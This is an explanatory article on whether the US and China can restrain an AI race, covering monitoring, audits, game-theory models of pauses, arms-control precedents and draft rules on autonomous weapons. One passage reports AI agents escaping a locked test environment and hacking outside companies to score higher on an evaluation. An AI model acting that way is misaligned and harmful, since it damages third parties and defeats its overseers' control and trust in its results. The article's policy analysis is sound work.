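# Can major powers restrain an AI race? Joint monitoring, independent model audits and other proposed limits

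## What an AI race is and what limits have been proposed

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies, to build and use more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals. The main contestants in 2026 are the United States, China, and the companies in both countries that develop frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Researchers, officials and company leaders have proposed many agreements to restrain parts of this competition, from bans on certain weapons to caps on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI safety and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed to any limit on what either may build.

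### What the powers compete over

Frontier models write software and do a growing share of AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. A better model therefore helps its owner build the next one, so a small lead could widen by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dates the start of a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026 and gives this process as its main cause.

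Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, and in the week of a November summit in Shenzhen it also tightened its rules on remote access to them. Experts told the Associated Press that the change closed a loophole worth billions of dollars in Nvidia chips (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

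Armed forces want AI for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence and operational planning. Governments can also clash with their own companies over how AI may be used. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition.

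Governments also have an economic reason to race. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was the most significant factor for competitiveness, productivity and growth in the medium term. "You snooze, you lose," she added, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's report. A government that takes this advice will see any limit on AI as harmful to its economy, even if the limit has a military purpose.

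### Why scholars dispute the phrase "arms race"

Politicians and journalists often compare AI competition to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy and society, whereas a nuclear warhead is only a weapon. Many prefer "technology race", but accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military applications.

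The choice of words affects what an agreement could look like. A cap on AI chips would affect hospitals and factories in a way that a cap on warheads does not, because the same chips can run medical diagnostic tools and military targeting systems. Hatz lists other differences that critics of the nuclear comparison have raised: AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how large the risks are.

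Other comparisons suggest other motives for racing. One study in the review, by Barnhart, uses the Space Race as its model and stresses prestige, which a country can pursue at great expense without any military need. Another, by Stafford and colleagues, combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward. In their model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. "Race" is therefore still a fair description of the behaviour, and the dispute over the term "arms race" is mostly about whether the word "arms" fits.

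### The parts of an agreement

Any agreement to limit AI needs a rule, a way to check that the parties follow it, and a response if one breaks it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has all three. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material, and the agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council.

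Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. It can involve joint monitoring, in which rival governments observe AI activity together or allow each other to observe theirs. It can also involve an independent audit, in which people who do not answer to a model's developer examine both the model and the developer. Monitoring and audits do not restrain anyone by themselves, although much of the discussion treats them as limits. An inspector's count of the chips in a building, for example, is useful only if a rule sets how many chips may be there or what their owner may do with them.

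Checks also have to be fast enough. The danger in an AI agreement is breakout, a secret advance by one party while the other keeps its word. The response window is the time the other party has to act before it loses its position. If a forbidden training run takes four months and its product would give a decisive advantage soon afterwards, the whole breakout could happen between two yearly inspections, however thorough they are.

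More intrusive checks would help, but they create a transparency–security trade-off, because enough openness to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. A similar problem arose in nuclear cooperation. According to Hatz, Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

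### The proposals, by what they restrict

Some proposals would restrict how AI is used, by keeping a person in charge of decisions to attack, keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, or monitoring systems that can sway elections or move financial markets. Others would put critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals, banks and communications, off limits to attack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The most ambitious proposals would restrict development itself, by limiting the compute used to build a model, how fast a model may help build its successor, or the release of models that have not passed outside tests. A fourth kind of agreement would only require governments to warn each other about incidents.

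These differences affect how compliance can be checked. A drone that needs a human command and one that does not may differ only in software, which a country can change after the inspectors leave. The victims of an attack on a power grid know that it happened, but may struggle to prove who did it. Large-scale AI development leaves more physical evidence because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. It also has the highest commercial and military stakes.

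Early proposals mostly left development alone. In 2021 Allen and West, in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, called for agreements on the military use of AI before armed forces had built it into their plans. Their article, for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, put forward six principles:

- military decisions that involve AI should respect human rights, accountability and the protection of civilians;
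- people should make the final decisions on missile launches, drone attacks and large-scale military action;
- states should keep AI out of the operational command and control of nuclear weapons;
- states should not, without provocation, steal vital commercial data or disrupt power grids, broadband, financial networks or medical facilities;
- states should be more open about how they test the safety of AI weapons;
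- oversight should include expert meetings, technical assistance, exchanges of information and periodic site inspections.

Allen and West insisted that China and Russia take part, since democracies would otherwise restrict themselves but not their adversaries. Their list covers uses and targets, but it does not limit model training or compute, or require audits of civilian models. It protects financial networks from attack but does not cover AI systems that trade on them, and it does not mention elections. The last principle provides for inspections, but Allen and West did not explain what inspectors would look for in a technology made largely of software. They also did not propose any response to a state that breaks the rules.

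The weakness of the models at the time helps explain why the older proposals did not address development. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense even in 2023, because researchers could learn almost nothing from the models of that time about the dangers of later ones. The table compares the older proposals with the newer ones. The rules and checks it lists are typical versions, and most have competing alternatives.

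| Proposed limit | Rule | Check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A person keeps control over decisions to attack | Shared test information, inspections | Governments agreed in Geneva in November to start drafting rules; no treaty |
| Critical infrastructure | No attacks on grids, hospitals or banks in peacetime | Technical tracing of attacks | Voluntary UN norm since 2015, not specific to AI |
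| Incident warnings | Each side tells the other about dangerous AI incidents | Comparison with each side's own information | US–China channel agreed in September |
| Elections | No covert use of AI to sway another country's vote | Monitoring of platforms and accounts | No US–China agreement |
| Financial markets | Limits on AI systems that can move markets | Trading records, supervision | National rules on automated trading; no US–China agreement |
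| Compute | Parties report or cap large training runs | Chip counts, joint monitoring of data centres | Proposal only; US export controls are one-sided |
| Model audits | Developers open frontier models to outside examination | Independent auditors | Voluntary US accord; no treaty |
| Pace of development | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Evaluators inside companies | Proposal for US law; not enacted |

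### Where the main parties stood in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both spoke about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing. The United States would still oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Trump called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, which has been his administration's official name for all AI since September. Elsewhere, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

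Xi met Trump the same day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

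The two positions are closer than such headlines suggest. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen included no specific rule or check, and he urged the APEC economies to adopt AI more widely. Trump had already agreed with Xi in September to set up a safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the November meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, though EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in that account.

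Pressure for firmer limits came largely from inside the American companies. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

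Amodei (2026) has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general power to pace the frontier. According to the summary by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that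 Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape regulation to their own advantage. He argued that large companies with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The strength of this argument depends on which developers the law covers. A threshold high enough to catch only frontier developers would spare most small firms but miss the smaller, freely downloadable models that, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried safety advocates.

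Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself and observes that Amodei's own company is winning. His objection supports public rules, which Congress has been slow to write. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, only a voluntary accord between the companies and the White House.

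Even a strict American law would not bind China. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and his September essay presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The United States made a comparable proposal at the United Nations in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Beijing could see an offer of joint restraint the same way if the chip export controls stay in place.

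## Why rivals race and when an agreement can hold

A government may race even if it would prefer that nobody did, because its worst outcome is to hold back while its rival races. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this fear rules out restraint and what could overcome it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies game theory to a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

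A leader that stops alone has a little time before the follower catches up. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81 percent of its progress at the start. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months, not six, to draw level after the leader stops. If the leader paused for longer, it would lose its position.

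Slower development at home can also increase the danger from abroad. Gan simulated a rule much like the waiting period Amodei wants, under which researchers may use only models that are some months old. The rule cut the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control involving the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But it raised the chance of such a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 87 percent, because the follower kept racing and caught up late in the process, when models are most dangerous. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The results describe a scenario and are not predictions, but they give a government a reason to refuse restraint unless its rival accepts it too.

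### The two-country game

In Gan's game, each country either pauses or continues its research on more capable models. If both pause, they cooperate. If both continue, they are in a contested race. If only one continues, it achieves a breakout while the other waits. The table shows what each result is worth to each country in Gan's main example.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
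| Leader pauses | Cooperation: 2.5 each | Leader waits: 0.6; follower breaks out: 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader breaks out: 3.2; follower waits: 0.6 | Contested race: 1.0 each |

These values come from assumptions about what governments want and fear. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. The four results are then:

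- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- contested race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan chose them as an illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

If the leader expects the follower to pause, it can get 3.2 by advancing or 2.5 by pausing. If it expects the follower to advance, it can get 1.0 by advancing or 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, and the follower faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither government is reckless or mistaken. A promise to pause does not help, because it does not change the numbers in the table.

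### What monitoring has to achieve

Monitoring can change the choice by adding the risk that a breakout will be exposed. In the game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Gan measures the level of monitoring as the average number of times a month that it would expose a continuing violation.

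If a finding comes within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of a contested race. If the finding comes too late, the cheater gets the full 3.2. With *m* findings a month and a window of *w* months, the chance of escaping detection for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country has no reason to cheat as long as

e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

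This holds when the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms shows that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, a figure that Gan calls the breakout temptation. With a window of 12 months, the countries need 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, and the chance of one within the window is 32 percent. This low rate is enough because a cheater who fails loses 1.5, more than twice the 0.7 that a cheater who escapes gains over cooperation.

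This kind of deterrence offers limited protection, because a country that cheats anyway at this level of monitoring still has a 68 percent chance of success. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take 0.192 findings a month, about six times as many. The threat works on a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it may fail against one that misjudges its chances or values control more highly.

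The countries would not accept that much monitoring. Each additional finding per month lowers each country's payoff by 27, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 over a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Even at that ceiling, a breakout against a 12-month window would succeed about half the time. The shortest window an agreement can survive is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

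The agreement depends on a credible threat to resume racing. By the time monitoring detects a violation, the injured country has already paid for the monitoring, so that expense doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting. It will race if the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the added cost and danger of racing. In the main example, the position is worth 1.2 and the added cost and danger total 0.8. Racing is therefore worth 0.4 more than waiting (1.0 versus 0.6), and the threat is credible.

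Gan also assumes that findings are truthful and public, and that governments act on them. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that US officials are "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because they want to protect the arms control process. This is a critic's view of the record, but it points to a political reason for inaction that Gan's payoffs omit. Better detection will not deter a rival that expects the United States to ignore violations.

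### How compute growth shortens the window

Countries that stop developing models may keep buying chips. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because it grows with the square root of compute. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and so closes the gap in less time.

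| Month of the pause | Time for follower to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Agreement can hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned 36-month pause. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get from racing. So both would rather give up the agreement, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed.

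The cost of monitoring makes a large difference. At half the cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement can hold through month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. At twice the cost, they would need a window of 13.79 months, which they do not have even on the first day, so no agreement is possible.

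If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. The date is also month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that slowed the purchase of chips as well as the training of models should therefore last longer. In Gan's illustration, requiring both countries to do the same safety research also makes cooperation safer, raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

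Agreements are harder between near-equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between them could not start at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and whether an agreement can hold depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement holds at the baseline cost, but if it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement can hold until month 12.4.

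Export controls that widen the American lead can make an agreement easier to police but less attractive to the country behind. Measures that slow the follower lengthen the response window. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 percent extends the window from 12 months to 13.5, and halving what it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9. But if the leader could expect 55 percent of strategic control in a contested race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperation and be more tempted to cheat, and the last workable date for an agreement would fall to month 10.8.

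The clock also depends on Gan's debatable assumption that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes its frozen models. In the main example, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months before restarting. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because it has far more research capacity. The shrinking window is therefore a danger only if a country can use a temporary lead before that milestone, for instance to gain a military advantage.

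### Fear of catastrophe as a reason for restraint

Gan's countries need monitoring because a breakout is worth more to them than cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for superintelligence, cooperation is worth more than a breakout. They start from the premises of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If that is true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that can defeat any army would also be ruinous for its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

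Winning the race is therefore worth much less than it seems. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Each does best by matching the other, which they call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification can then be far from perfect, because it only has to reassure countries that already want to comply.

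A race can start even on this view. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, with a result it considers just as bad. The United States would then build superintelligence, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

Whether the powers face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can depend on how dangerous their leaders believe the technology to be. In Gan's example, a secret advance by one country alone carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments put that chance above 34 percent and everything else stayed the same, the expected payoff from a secret advance would fall below the 2.5 from cooperation. Neither country would then want to cheat on a rival it trusted to comply, even without inspectors.

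Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map this dependence in more detail. In their model a frontrunner and a laggard choose between a pause and a race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win, how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four situations can follow:

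- in "Safe Harmony", both countries fear catastrophe enough to pause;
- in "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to pause;
- in "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it;
- in "Preemption", both race, even if they know that the race may end in ruin.

Preemption dominates when the countries are nearly level, which fits Gan's finding that near equals have the least time to respond. A pause is more feasible when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win.

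Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but likely to grow as people become more worried. Their evidence is mostly open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is weak evidence about the views of the people who would decide. In these models, a president's estimate of the danger matters more than the public's, and in November 2026 Trump still described AI as almost completely good.

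Restraint may also be possible without a treaty. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits both end if a disaster occurs, and suggests that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the most capable model gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the stable result is a slower pace, in which the leading company stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Between these extremes, either outcome is possible, depending on what the companies expect of each other. These results assume that the companies can see each other's progress. When each could hide new capabilities for a time, restraint was harder to sustain because a cheater could build a larger lead before its rival responded. Shared fear of disaster therefore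 reduces how much monitoring rivals need, but may not eliminate that need.

Too much fear can undermine an agreement. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a higher risk than in Gan's main example. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious frontrunner also gives a bolder laggard an opportunity for subversion, so fear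 is a dependable restraint only when both governments share it.

What each government believes about the other is also uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues report, it pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But a company's business plan does not prove that there is a national race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and warn the United States not to provoke it. They describe a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. AI makes the dilemma worse because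 AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead.

### What inspections give away

Gan's game treats monitoring as an expense, such as spending on inspectors and equipment. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this expense is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war, and that the larger problem is what inspectors learn. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

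An agreement therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that without this transparency–security trade-off, rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could make inspections as thorough as necessary. When the trade-off is severe, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

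Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had suspended its programmes would also have shown the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam, how to reach him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Washington took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it still had something to hide.

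Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction, which took years. They made no such agreement on armies or air forces. Inspectors would have had to enter factories and depots to tell military aircraft production from civilian, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The United States and the Soviet Union followed the same pattern. Talks on a freeze of nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded after satellites had made it possible to check missile silos. Mobile medium-range missiles could be hidden from satellites, so a ban on them needed inspectors. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear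 Forces Treaty of 1987 therefore gave inspectors narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was banned without recording the design of the permitted ones.

How severe the trade-off would be for AI depends on what an agreement covers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, it argues that arms control is most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all of it would be unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would need huge, visible data centres, which a country could keep separate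 from the computers that run its military AI.

That separation looks difficult in 2026 because the companies that develop frontier models also sell them to businesses and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their case would weaken if developers could spread a training run across many sites or needed much less compute. Cyber weapons pose an even harder problem because they are useful mainly while secret. Listing them for inspectors would make them largely ineffective, whereas shells in a depot work just as well after being counted.

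The trade-off also limits what cheaper monitoring can achieve. Halving the cost of inspections adds almost 13 months to the agreement in Gan's example, but only because money is the limiting factor there. If secrecy is the limiting factor, cheaper inspections don't help, and the countries need checks that reveal less. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state has complied, though both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better sensors that work from outside a country could also help. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, since outsiders can already observe much of what happens in them. This is discouraging for an agreement with China, which is less open.

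### What great powers have agreed to give up

Great powers have limited their weapons before, but in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The paper lists the international arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and explains why the apparent exceptions do not count.

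The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but those weapons endangered their own users and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans stationing nuclear weapons in space, which few people then considered militarily useful, but it does not stop countries from developing such weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that could not yet have changed the balance of power, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

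Reductions in nuclear arsenals fit the pattern too. Once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little, and the two could agree to limits in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties. AI may never reach a point where further progress adds so little. If each improvement in a model keeps bringing a large advantage, rivals will still have a strong incentive to continue.

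The claim is persuasive as a warning but hard to disprove. Historians can usually find a substitute for a weapon that states gave up, or a reason it was not very useful, and they may treat a government's willingness to accept a limit as the evidence that the weapon mattered little. Governments also have several motives at once. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to argue that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. The interwar naval treaties are also a partial exception, because they restrained battleship construction for over a decade, although the powers kept building other arms.

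When rivals negotiate may matter as much as which weapon they want to limit. Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the work on the trade-off, examines this timing in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, she finds that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control. One government's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what its successor will do.

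Emery-Xu and colleagues see a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, in which a small group of powers prevents others from acquiring a technology and agrees on norms for its use. For AI, this could mean that the United States and China jointly restrict the spread of frontier models while both continue to develop them. That would reduce the number of racers, but the main race would continue.

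A verified pause between the two governments would go further than any treaty on Emery-Xu and colleagues' list. The biological weapons ban may be the nearest precedent, but they do not accept it as an exception, partly because such weapons could harm the side that used them. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would also endanger its maker. If both governments came to believe this, they would have a reason for restraint that they never had with battleships or missile defences. But the powers that gave up biological weapons could rely on nuclear ones instead, whereas superintelligence may have no such substitute. The Soviet Union also violated the biological weapons ban, so a pause would need verification even if both sides believed they shared the danger.

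## Limits on autonomous weapons and military decisions by AI

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than limits on any other use of AI. Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of rules that a future agreement could contain, but in November they failed to agree that the rules should be binding. The presidents of the United States and China have also made two short pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches and other military decisions.

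### Which weapons the rules would cover

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted the rules over three years. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, describes such a system as one or more weapons, linked to other technology, that can find a target, choose it and attack it with no operator stepping in. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it only damages objects.

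According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the September version of the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its main function or its designers' purpose. He said that if soldiers pick out a particular formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets themselves. But if they name only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon determines which tanks to attack, the definition covers it.

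A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds something to attack. Some send video to an operator, who chooses the target and orders the dive. Others can search for a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle and attack without a further order. A munition that can operate either way counts as autonomous even when an operator is steering it by hand, so an army can't escape the rules by promising to leave the automatic mode off. But a software update that adds an automatic mode could bring thousands of existing drones under the rules at once.

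Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. The crew may have only seconds to react, so in automatic mode the gun finds, selects and fires at an incoming missile by itself. The definition covers this gun, but meeting the definition doesn't make a weapon illegal. Navies have relied on such guns since about 1980 and could almost certainly keep them under the draft rules, because the guns fire at missiles within a small area and a sailor can switch them off.

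A drone that depends on a radio link is harder to classify, because an enemy can jam the link in the middle of an attack. The answer depends on what the drone's software does next:

- If the drone lands or flies home, the definition does not cover it, because it cannot attack without an operator.
- If it continues towards a tank that the operator has already marked, a person has selected the target, so it probably falls outside the definition too.
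- If it searches for another tank, the definition covers it, and did so before the link failed, because the drone had this capability all along.

All three drones could have the same airframe, camera and processor. The drone that continues towards a marked tank also poses a risk that the definition doesn't cover, because an ambulance may have stopped beside the tank and nobody can call off the attack.

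### What the rules would ban

The draft bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The December version prohibits the use of systems that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits the use of systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. An army could use any other system as long as it kept enough human judgement and control.

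Most of this repeats existing law, which forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The rule on anticipating effects is the most useful part because it applies the law to unpredictability, which autonomy makes worse. Under this rule, a commander could not lawfully use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, even if it had not yet hit a civilian.

The December draft also had a paragraph against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch removed it in the last week of talks. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. It matters for an arms race because rules that cover only use let a state build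 and store weapons it has promised not to use.

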